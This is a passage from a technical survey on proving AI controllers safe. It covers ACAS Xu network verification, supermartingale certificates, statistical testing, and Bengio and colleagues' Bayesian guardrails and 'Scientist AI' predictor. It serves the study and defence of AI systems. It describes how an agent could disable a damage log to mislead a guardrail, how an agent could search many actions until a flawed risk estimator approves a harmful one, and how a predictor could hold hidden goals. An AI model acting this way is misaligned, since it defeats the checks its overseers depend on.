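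The proof held for accelerations up to 5 ft/s² away from the expected values, but failed at 6. It also failed when the pilot responded three seconds late, because the network kept reversing its advice. A late response to "descend" could bring the aircraft to a position where "climb" looked better. Adding a rule against a second reversal restored the proof.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines the prototype ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. The analysis assumes favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flies straight. The method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network, which makes the number of possible inputs finite. It then works backwards from every possible near collision to check whether an encounter could lead there.

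Within about a minute it found such encounters, and the original networks, without the rounding, failed in them too. In one, a faster intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the network turned the aircraft back into that path. Bak and Tran proved, however, that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. To rely on that proof, an engineer must install the rounding step along with the networks.

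Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) apply the formulas for the tables to networks in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start from the region in which Jeannin and colleagues proved that a safe advisory exists. If the network chooses a safe advisory in every state of this region, the aircraft stays in the region and never has a near collision. A shield works by the same induction, but here a program checks all the network's choices in advance instead of blocking bad ones in flight.

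With an intruder in level flight, the vertical network that Teuber and colleagues tested passed for two of the eight possible previous advisories (excluding "clear of conflict") and failed for the other six. In one failure, the network switched from a climb to a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. Julian and Kochenderfer had proved a similar network safe, but they followed encounters from the moment alerts begin. Teuber and colleagues checked every state from which a safe advisory exists, even states the network would never have steered the aircraft into.

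### Adding probabilities

All these proofs ask whether a collision is possible at all, however unlikely. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of a near collision. For each cell c, the limit is

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · [ max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′) ]

Here A(c) contains every advisory the network might give in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and Cᵢ contains the cells that combination could lead to. As in a robust MDP, the calculation assumes the worst case, but here the uncertainty comes from the size of the cells, so smaller cells reduce it. In a simplified version of the problem, the first set of cells gave a useless limit of 100%. Splitting the cells that mattered most reduced the limit to 2.7%.

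For the full vertical system, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It showed that the probability of a near collision is below 6.05% from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. This limit holds for a deliberately pessimistic model in which the pilot has a 20% chance of accelerating in the wrong direction at each step after an alert. It applies to the worst starting state, so it does not predict how often real aircraft would come too close.

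### A certificate for the whole loop

A different kind of proof uses a single function V that gives every state a number, roughly a measure of danger. Let the policy be fixed, let s₀ be the starting state, and let p be the acceptable probability of harm. The function is a certificate if it meets four conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state;
- V(s₀) ≤ 1;
- V(s) ≥ 1/p in every unsafe state;
- E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s) in every other state, where s′ is the next state under the policy.

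The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is then at most p. For the proof, we stop each run when it enters an unsafe state. The expected value of V never rises, so after n steps it is still at most 1. Let qₙ be the probability that the run has entered an unsafe state by then. Those runs contribute at least qₙ/p to the expected value, and the others contribute at least zero. Therefore qₙ/p ≤ 1, so qₙ ≤ p. This holds for every n, so it also holds for a run of unlimited length.

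A process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale. The result is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

Suppose a robot walks on a long wooden walkway with a drop at one end. In strong wind, its policy takes it one plank away from the drop with probability 0.6 and one plank closer with probability 0.4. It starts 12 planks from the drop. If x is its distance from the drop in planks, the function

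V(x) = (3/2)^(12 − x)

equals 1 at the start and about 130 at the drop. One step away from the drop multiplies V by 2/3 and one step closer multiplies it by 3/2, so the expected next value is (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2) · V = V. All four conditions hold with p = 1/130, and the robot falls with probability at most 0.77%, however long it walks.

If the wind is stronger than in the model and the robot moves closer with probability 0.45, V rises by about 4% per step on average, and the certificate is invalid. The true probability of a fall is then 9%. An engineer who knows only that the probability of moving closer is between 0.35 and 0.45 can require the fourth condition to hold for every value in that range. The function (11/9)^(12 − x) meets this requirement and gives the correct worst-case limit of 9%.

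When the agent sees the state and follows a fixed rule, a certificate exists for every policy that meets the limit. One such certificate is V(s), the true probability of harm from s divided by p. Before harm occurs, this probability stays the same on average from one step to the next, so the fourth condition holds exactly. Reinforcement learning often estimates expected future results as a value function, and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) examines the link between value functions and certificates.

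### How a network learns a certificate

Few systems are simple enough for an engineer to write V down, so a second network can learn it. One network is the policy. The other takes a state as input and outputs V, with a final layer that rules out negative numbers. Training reduces a penalty for violations of the other three conditions at sampled states:

Σ max(0, V(s₀) − 1) + Σ max(0, 1/p − V(s_u)) + Σ max(0, E[V(s′) | s] − V(s) + m)

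The first sum runs over starting states, the second over unsafe states s_u, and the third over the rest, with a small safety margin m. Training can adjust the policy at the same time, which may make a certificate easier to find.

A penalty of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. A separate verifier has to extend the result to all the states between them, and it does so by limiting how quickly each part of the system can change. Suppose that moving the state by a distance d changes V by at most L_V · d and the policy's action by at most L_π · d. Suppose also that changing the state and action by a total of d changes the next state by at most L_f · d. Then the difference E[V(s′) | s] − V(s) changes by at most K · d, where

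K = L_V · (1 + L_f · (1 + L_π))

If the expected value of V falls by at least K · d at a grid point, the fourth condition holds at every state within distance d of that point. The verifier checks the other conditions similarly. If a check fails, the verifier uses a finer grid or adds the failing states to the training data, and the learner trains again. *A learner-verifier framework for neural network controllers and certificates of stochastic systems*, a 2023 paper by Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, is named after this cycle. The learner needs no guarantee of its own, because the proof depends only on the verifier.

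The number of grid points needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. With L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, K is 40. If V falls by 0.1 on average at every grid point, each state must lie within 0.0025 of a grid point, so the grid needs about 200 points per unit of length in each dimension. If each variable ranges over one unit, two variables require about 40,000 points and four require about 1.6 billion.

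Strict limits make this worse. For p = 10⁻⁶, V must rise from 1 to a million between the starting state and the unsafe states, so L_V is likely to be very large. Badings, Koops, Junges and Jansen use logarithmic certificates, which reduce that range to between 0 and about 14.

### How large a system these methods can handle

All these networks are tiny by the standards of modern machine learning. The largest that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, and they report that related work on safety over unlimited time had handled at most 30 in similar settings. Tools that check robustness around single inputs can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they cover only a very small part of the input space.

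One benchmark in *Closing the Loop* (2026) has a controller with three hidden layers of 100 units for a mechanical system with four state variables. The task is to show that the system stays within fixed limits for 20 steps, from starting states that vary by only 0.1 in each variable. Researchers have put more effort into widening the range of specifications. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) covers requirements such as returning repeatedly to a charging station.

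Partial observability adds a further difficulty when the agent has memory. The agent's next action depends on its memory as well as the state, so V must take both as inputs, and the fourth condition must hold for every combination of the two. For a robot with four physical variables and a recurrent network with 64 memory values, V has 68 inputs, far too many for a grid. Extracting a finite-state controller avoids this problem because the verifier needs only one copy of the physical state space for each memory node.

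Another option is to give the controller no memory and model its state estimate as the true state plus a bounded error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) verifies controllers with uncertain states using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard technique for calculating the worst-case behaviour of continuous systems. The guarantee holds for estimation errors within the bound, and is easier to obtain than one for an agent that gathers and remembers information.

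### Certification against perturbed observations

The simplest such guarantee concerns one decision. A network is locally robust at an input x, with radius r, if changing each component of x by at most r never changes the network's choice. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used Reluplex to test this at five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advisory. At another, they proved robustness for changes of up to 0.025 but found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory. Proving the same property for all inputs requires two copies of the network, and they managed such proofs only for small networks.

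Local robustness does not guarantee a correct decision, since a network can give the same wrong advisory throughout the region, and a changed advisory may be harmless. Safety depends on what happens when errors occur at every step. Julian and Kochenderfer tried to prove safety for position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, but the queries took about 100 times as long and the proof failed. In many cells, the network could give either "strong left" or "strong right", so in the worst case the aircraft would keep switching between them until it met the intruder.

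Camera images pose a more basic problem because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are unsafe. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) splits the agent into two parts, a network that predicts the physical state from an image and a policy that acts on that prediction. The safety specification can then refer to positions and speeds. Given a limit on how much each image can change, the method bounds the error in the predicted state and uses that bound to derive a set of possible actions and next states. The certificate covers a fixed number of steps in an environment with deterministic transitions.

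A POMDP treats sensor errors as random, with known probabilities, and allows large errors if they are rare enough. A perturbation certificate needs no probabilities and covers even errors chosen by an attacker, but only up to a fixed size. For the robot at the bridge, a certificate for small changes in the sensor reading does not cover a sensor that reports "sound" when the bridge is rotten, because that reading is completely wrong.

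### Statistical testing

Engineers can also treat the policy as a black box and count failures. As with a transition that never appears in the data, a failure that never occurs in n independent trials still has an upper limit on its probability. For 3,000 trials and 95% confidence, this limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The limit is approximately 3/n. It applies equally to a table, a small network or one with billions of parameters, and to agents with any kind of memory.

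The trials must be independent, so 3,000 consecutive seconds of one flight do not count as 3,000 trials. The engineer must also fix the policy before the trials. If a team tests ten policies for 3,000 trials each and picks one that never failed, the limit at the same confidence level rises to about 0.18%. A team that retrains a network after a failure needs new trials.

The result also applies only to the distribution of situations in the trials. Suppose a network fails whenever the intruder is very fast, and such intruders make up 0.05% of the test encounters. The chance of no failure in 3,000 trials is then 22%. If the operator moves the system to an airspace where 5% of intruders are that fast, the failure rate becomes 5%, or 50 times the limit from the tests. An engineer who can show that no type of encounter is more than k times as common in the new airspace can multiply the old limit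 by k, but the trials do not provide the knowledge needed to show this.

Large random tests of the ACAS Xu prototype can miss failures that a formal method finds. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch found about 17 near collisions on average. When their heights were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches found none. A batch with no failures would correctly limit the failure rate to about two in a million for the distribution it sampled, but it would miss every failure that the formal method found within a minute. In all the simulations with converging heights, no failure involved an aircraft faster than 343 ft/s, while the formal method found one at 964 ft/s.

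The statistical limit still holds if extreme speeds are as rare in service as in the tests, because the failures will then be rare too. It is no longer guaranteed if an attacker can choose the encounter or if people change how they use the airspace.

### What each method assumes about the environment

A Reluplex proof about a single decision needs no environment model at all, which is why it cannot rule out a collision. The other methods need different kinds of information:

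| Method | What must be correct | An error that invalidates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Following all possible encounters | Limits on every movement | A pilot accelerates less than the assumed minimum |
| Supermartingale certificate | Transition probabilities, or a set that contains them | Wind pushes the robot towards the drop more often |
| Perturbation certificate | Limits on sensor error, and the way the system moves | Fog causes a larger error than the limit |
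| Statistical testing | The distribution of the trials | Fast intruders become more common |

Wider limits on movement make the first method more trustworthy but its proofs harder to obtain. Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume a narrower range of movements than the MDP that produced their tables allows, because the MDP gives small probabilities to movements that could cause a collision. A certificate can allow those movements if they are rare enough, but its guarantee then depends on those probabilities. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) addresses families of models whose probabilities depend on parameters, which brings certificates closer to the robust guarantees that interval models give.

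Certificates also make some changes in the environment easier to handle. The fourth condition applies to each state separately, so if part of the walkway becomes slippery, the check remains valid everywhere else. If V is at least 20 throughout the slippery part and in every unsafe state, the probability that the robot ever enters the slippery part or an unsafe state is at most 5%, whatever happens on the slippery planks. *VeRecycle* (2025) is a method for recovering guarantees after a system changes.

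An operator can also monitor V while the robot works. If the model is right, V reaches 20 on at most 5% of runs, so reaching it more often is evidence that the model is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies this kind of monitoring. The monitor needs the true state, however, and a faulty sensor could keep the calculated V low while the robot approaches the drop.

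Statistical testing needs no environment model if the trials take place in the real environment, but each failure there does real harm. Most tests of dangerous systems therefore use a simulator, so the limit they place on the failure probability applies only to the simulator.

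## Can an agent bound the risk of harm without knowing which of its theories is true?

Several environment models can fit the same data but make different predictions about whether an action is dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail for this case. They define a theory as an environment model that also gives a probability of harm. The guardrail computes the posterior probability of each theory given the data so far, then judges every action by the highest probability of harm that any still-plausible theory gives it. A theory's predictions may depend on the whole history, so the agent does not have to observe the state.

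Suppose a delivery robot could save time by crossing a frozen pond, and three theories about the ice fit its data:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of falling through |
|---|---|---|
| The ice is thick everywhere | 94% | 0.1% |
| The ice is thin near the bank | 5% | 2% |
| A warm spring has weakened the middle | 1% | 60% |

The risk averaged over the posterior is 0.8%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the crossing under a 2% limit. If the prior is right, this average is also the long-run frequency of harm over many ponds with similar data. But if this pond has a spring, the risk is 60%. To keep the risk under the limit whichever theory is true, the guardrail has to use the highest risk under any plausible theory, and the difficulty is deciding which theories are still plausible.

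### The bound for independent data

The posterior of a theory is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. If the observations are independent draws from the true theory, the theories form a countable list in which no two are equivalent, and the true theory has a positive prior, then its posterior tends to one. After some number N of observations, its posterior therefore stays higher than that of every other theory.

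The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. For the pond, the products are 0.00094, 0.001 and 0.006, so it picks the spring theory and estimates the risk at 60%. Bengio and colleagues prove that after N observations this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. Let w* and h* be the posterior and probability of harm of the true theory, and w and h those of the theory the guardrail picked. The guardrail chose the largest product, so w·h ≥ w*·h*. After N observations w* ≥ w, so w*·h ≥ w·h ≥ w*·h*, and therefore h ≥ h*.

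The theorem does not give the value of N, and the estimate can be badly wrong before that point. If the spring is real but its posterior is only 0.1%, its product falls to 0.0006. The guardrail then picks the thin bank and estimates the risk at 2%. Independence is also unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

### The bound for dependent data

The second bound does not assume independence and holds from the first step. Its proof shows that the posterior probability of the true theory rarely falls far below its prior.

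Let wᵢ be the current posterior of theory i, and Pᵢ(z) the probability that theory i gives to the next observation being z. Write w and P*(z) for the true theory. After the agent observes z, Bayes' rule gives the true theory a new posterior w′, where

1/w′ = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(z) / (w · P*(z))

The next observation really is z with probability P*(z). Multiplying by P*(z) and adding up over all possible observations cancels P*(z) and gives the expected value:

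E[1/w′] = (1/w) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Σ_z Pᵢ(z) = 1/w

The last step holds because each theory's probabilities sum to one, and so do the posteriors. The left side can be smaller than 1/w if the true theory rules out an observation that another theory allows. The inverse posterior of the true theory is therefore a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies to it as it does to a safety certificate. The probability that 1/w ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

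Suppose the footbridge is rotten and the robot's prior belief in rot is 0.2, so the inverse of that belief is 5. A "sound" report from its sensor has probability 0.2 and would lower the belief to 5.3%, raising the inverse to 19. A "rotten" report has probability 0.8 and would raise the belief to 67%, lowering the inverse to 1.5. The expected inverse after one report is 0.2 × 19 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 5, the same as its starting value. On a rotten bridge, the robot's belief in rot therefore falls below 1% with probability at most 5%, however many reports it receives.

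To turn this into a guardrail, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and choose a cutoff α. A theory is plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the plausible set, and

probability of harm under the true theory ≤ the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

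for every action at every step. The plausible set is an uncertainty set U that the agent revises as data arrive, and δ is the probability that U ever excludes the truth. The Clopper-Pearson intervals used earlier need independent trials and a fixed sample size, while this set needs neither. In exchange, it depends on the prior.

Nobody can improve much on the limit for the posterior without stronger assumptions. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true theory gives the first observation a probability of δ, while a false theory predicts it with certainty. With probability δ, the observation occurs and the posterior of the true theory drops to roughly δ times its prior, if that prior is small. Later data cannot raise the posterior again because the two theories agree about everything after the first observation.

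The bound also applies to one action at a time, so the risk compounds over a run, as it does with the belief-envelope shield. If each action has a 10% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm in 25 actions is 93%.

### What the caution costs

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely theories and the engineers accept a 5% chance that the plausible set ever excludes the true one. The cutoff α must then be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Each theory starts with a posterior of about 0.001, twenty times the cutoff, so any one of them can block an action.

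The set of plausible theories shrinks slowly as data arrive. Even when the true theory has nearly all the posterior probability, a false theory stays in the set until it is about 20,000 times less probable. If the observations are rewards with a standard deviation of one, and the false theory's prediction of the average reward is off by one, removing it takes about 20 observations.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that avoids the cutoff. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. With 1,024 theories, this multiplies the product by 20,480, so the bound is usually above 100% and therefore uninformative.

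Realistic theories make the problem much worse. A common choice of prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, or about 125 characters of text, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹ and the cutoff must be about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. Suppose a false theory is identical to the true one except that crossing this pond is fatal in it. If that exception takes 200 bits to describe, the false theory's posterior is about 10⁻⁶⁰ times that of the true one. The ratio stays the same until the robot tries the crossing, because the two theories agree about everything else. The false theory's posterior is therefore far above the cutoff, so the guardrail blocks the crossing, along with every other untried action that can be described in a few hundred bits.

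Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. They note that simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data, and they suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a bandit, a problem named after slot machines in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms has a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. An arm's mean reward is the number of places where both its list and a single hidden list of the same length have a one. Each pull adds noise with a standard deviation of one. The agent's theories are the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values of the hidden list.

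If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the limit near the mean reward that the best arm has on average, so an arm with exactly that mean explodes on half its pulls. The agent favours arms with high expected reward, which are also the most likely to explode. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes:

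| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory, which a real agent would not know | Almost none at strict thresholds, many at 10% | Usually higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at strict thresholds, many at looser ones | Usually lower than with the true theory |
| Plausible set, α close to 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
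| Plausible set, α close to 1 | Many, because it rarely rejects an action | Higher up to a point, then reduced by early explosions |
| Rule for independent data | Few | Low, as with α close to 0 |

With α close to zero, the guardrail stayed very cautious even when the threshold was loose. With α close to 1, the set shrinks towards the most probable theory, so the guardrail takes almost no account of uncertainty about which theory is true. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But the theorem gives no guarantee here once α exceeds 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

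In a second test, the agent pulled arms at random with no guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues compared the plausible-set estimates with the true probabilities. For larger α, the estimates were at least as high as the true probabilities far more often than the theorem requires. That overall rate is misleading because it came mostly from the less dangerous arms. On arms that exploded half the time, the estimates for large α were usually too low.

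The experiment also favours the posterior average, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the agent's own prior. This made the average correctly calibrated over many episodes. The worst-case rule is meant for situations where nobody can rely on the prior that much, and the experiment did not test such a situation.

### What the bound takes for granted

The true theory must have a positive prior, and the engineers need a lower limit on that prior to choose α. If they overestimate it, the cutoff will be too high, and the true theory can drop out of the set more often than δ allows. It is also hard to give the true theory a positive prior when it involves continuous quantities. If a sensor's error rate can be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero. A grid of 1,000 values avoids this, but the true rate probably lies between two of them,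 in which case realizability fails.

The agent must also compute the posterior. With 1,024 theories a computer can do this exactly, but nobody can list every theory of how a city or an economy works. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate posteriors, and they acknowledge that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. The set depends on theories with tiny probabilities, and an estimator accurate to within 0.1 percentage points is too imprecise to show whether such a theory is above or below a cutoff of 0.00005.

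Recording harm raises a different problem. Suppose one theory predicts when the robot damages something, and a second predicts when the damage log shows an entry. While the log works, they make identical predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. If the robot then disables the log and breaks a window, the log shows nothing, as the second theory predicted. The evidence now counts against the first theory, even though it is right about harm.

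Bengio and colleagues offer a partial solution. Until the log first fails, both theories remain in the plausible set with a probability that approaches one as α shrinks. If the first theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If that attempt gets through, the data become misleading and the protection weakens.

Finally, the agent that proposes actions may find errors in the risk estimator. The theorem covers all actions at once, so with an exact posterior the bound holds however hard the agent searches. With a learned estimator, more searching can greatly increase the chance that a harmful action is approved. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that proposes one harmful action has a 0.01% chance of getting it approved, but an agent that proposes 10,000 has a 63% chance of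 getting at least one approved. How to correct for this is another open problem in the 2024 paper.

### Scientist AI

A trained estimator might also have goals of its own, and if it were used as a guardrail, it could approve actions that serve those goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that is meant to estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal. Its world model generates theories about causes and effects, ideally in proportion to their posterior probabilities. A neural network, called the inference machine, then estimates the probability of Y given X by approximating the average over those theories. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm, and block the action if that probability were too high.

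Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but could only output probabilities. It would have no memory between questions, and its training should give it no goals. Each consistent question has one correct answer, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, which removes the answer's influence from the prediction.

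Training on a finite budget leaves errors, and the most serious for a safety bound is a missing theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They propose giving the system all existing scientific theories as a starting point and using stricter thresholds where its estimates are uncertain. Neither measure helps if nobody has thought of the dangerous possibility. The 2024 guardrail cannot block anything on the basis of a theory that its generator never produces, even if that theory is true.

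### The 2026 argument for honest predictors

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a formal safety argument. A preliminary step divides the statements the predictor learns from into two kinds. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone said something, such as "the operator wrote that the bridge is sound". Whether the bridge is sound is a separate, hidden variable, and the predictor must estimate its probability. The aim is for the predictor to explain what people write without imitating it. The paper sets out requirements for the preliminary step but no algorithm.

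Training pushes the predictor towards the posterior given a fixed dataset. It must never reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers in the world. The paper calls this condition consequence-invariance. Reinforcement learning on users' approval would violate it, as would choosing between two trained versions by how well each did after release.

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, as does a rise from one in a million to two in a million. If the predicted increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

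A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its answers over the whole deployment raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount. To bound the chance that training produces one, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are initialised at random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band. Then, at every stage of training,

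probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C · R

The proof is that the share of dangerous predictors is at most C · R in each band, and therefore at most C · R over all the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The hard part is showing that C · R is small. For R, the paper considers harms that require many coordinated errors. In its example, the predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. To cause that harm, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 dangerous replies to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

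The theorem does not assume independence, and the errors of neural networks are rarely independent. One defect, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band had that defect, R would be at least 1%. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that R can be much larger if the dangerous errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary with little effect on the loss.

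The argument for a small C is that nothing in consequence-invariant training favours dangerous predictors. But training regularly finds networks that random initialisation would practically never produce. Sorting predictors by loss removes the part of this effect that comes from lower loss, but training may still strongly favour some predictors over others with the same loss, and this bias could correlate with danger by accident. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed in practice. If tests found many dangerous predictors in one band, they would show that R is large, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the chance of a dangerous predictor as extremely small under stated conditions, but the theorem gives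 no figure for that chance.

The paper separately assumes that even the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail. A limit on each answer does not ensure this. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000. With this assumption, the paper has a simpler result that needs neither C nor R: the system becomes safe in the limit as computing power grows and the predictor approaches the posterior. That result does not cover a predictor trained with any fixed amount of computing power.

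### Objections and replies

One objection is that a system trained to predict well could learn to make the world more predictable. The 2026 paper's reply is that the dataset is fixed before training, so changing the world can't lower the loss. Observations made after release may enter the dataset for a later predictor, but only as ordinary evidence. Fixing the dataset answers the objection for a single training run, but developers could bring back selection of predictors for their consequences if they kept revising the method according to how earlier predictors had behaved in use.

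A predictor might also acquire a goal by chance. The formal version of consequence-invariance rules out some goals by symmetry. Suppose a value moves left or right at each step, the published forecast influences the move, and nothing else distinguishes the two directions. A predictor that respects the symmetry must treat +5 and −5 as mirror images, so it cannot steer the value towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer the value towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap. It also requires only the training process to be symmetric, so an individual predictor it produces may not be. For the remaining cases, the paper relies on dangerous predictors being rare.

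Publishing a forecast can make it come true. A published 5% chance that a bank will fail might keep depositors calm, while a published 80% might start a run, so either forecast would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to ordinary program code outside the predictor. This code must follow explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

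The hardest objection concerns latent knowledge, information that a network contains but does not report. The proposed system must explain its answers in plain-language statements, and the predictor assigns each statement a probability, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion lowers accuracy in training. The paper acknowledges that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal representations may have no verbal equivalent. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes the more limited claim that such a system may leave out information it contains, but its confident answers can be trusted.

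Critics may also say that useful AI has to act, by running experiments or using tools. The reply is to put these actions in separate code that consults the predictor. The paper leaves the safety of agents built this way to future work.

### Which premises the new argument relaxes

The 2026 argument treats the four premises of the 2024 bound differently:

| Premise in 2024 | Treatment in 2026 |
|---|---|
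| The true theory has a positive prior | The safety bound does not use it; the argument for accuracy still assumes that a correct model exists |
| The agent can compute the posterior | Relaxed: the predictor may be wrong, provided that C · R is small |
| Harm is recorded correctly | Partly relaxed: a report of harm is separate from harm itself |
| The acting agent does not exploit the estimator | Not relaxed: hostile questions and agents built on the predictor are out of scope |

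The safety bound does not need a true theory because it is a weaker guarantee, which measures harm under the posterior rather than in the real environment. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a predictor that ignores the hazard counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes of this kind. They argue that a correct model exists because language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific theory.

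Separating reports from facts helps when a person writes a false entry in a damage log, because the predictor can doubt the writer. It helps less when someone has tampered with an instrument, because the predictor treats direct measurements as facts. The paper proposes data-quality checks for suspicious readings.

The new guardrail also replaces the worst-case rule with the predictor's estimate of the posterior average, so a single improbable theory can no longer block every untried action. But in the frozen pond example, its initial risk estimate would be 0.8% even if the spring were real and the true risk were 60%.

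## Can an agent learn safely when some mistakes are irreversible?

A robot at a frozen pond can find out whether the ice will hold by walking onto it, but if the ice breaks, the robot cannot use what it has learned. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees do not account for this problem, because they work by trying every option and keeping what succeeds. If an agent tries 100 untested actions, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

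The usual guarantees concern regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns than a reference policy would. An algorithm is successful if its average regret per step goes to zero as the run gets longer. A thousand crashes in a million steps may hardly affect that average, but only if the agent can carry on after each crash. Some researchers ensure this by resetting the agent at regular intervals, and others assume that it can reach any state from any other. Researchers also commonly compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so if it has permanently damaged its robot, the reward it can no longer earn because of the damage doesn't count as regret.

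Without such assumptions, trial and error cannot give a guarantee, because an untried action could turn out extremely well or disastrously and the agent cannot tell which. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore lets the agent ask a mentor for help, such as a human driver who can take over a self-driving car.

### The chance of avoiding every catastrophe

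At each step of their model, the agent observes an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he or she would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. Over T steps,

probability of no catastrophe = μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just the average per step, to go to zero as T grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

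The mentor's answers help only if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. This assumption is called local generalization. Let each input be a list of n numbers, and let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x. For some constant L, all inputs x and x′ and every step t must satisfy

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

The left side is the change in safety when the agent does in x what the mentor did in x′. Suppose L is one percentage point per centimetre of ice, and the mentor walked across ice 12 cm thick. If a robot copies this on ice 11.5 cm thick, its risk is at most half a percentage point higher than if it followed the mentor's advice for that ice.

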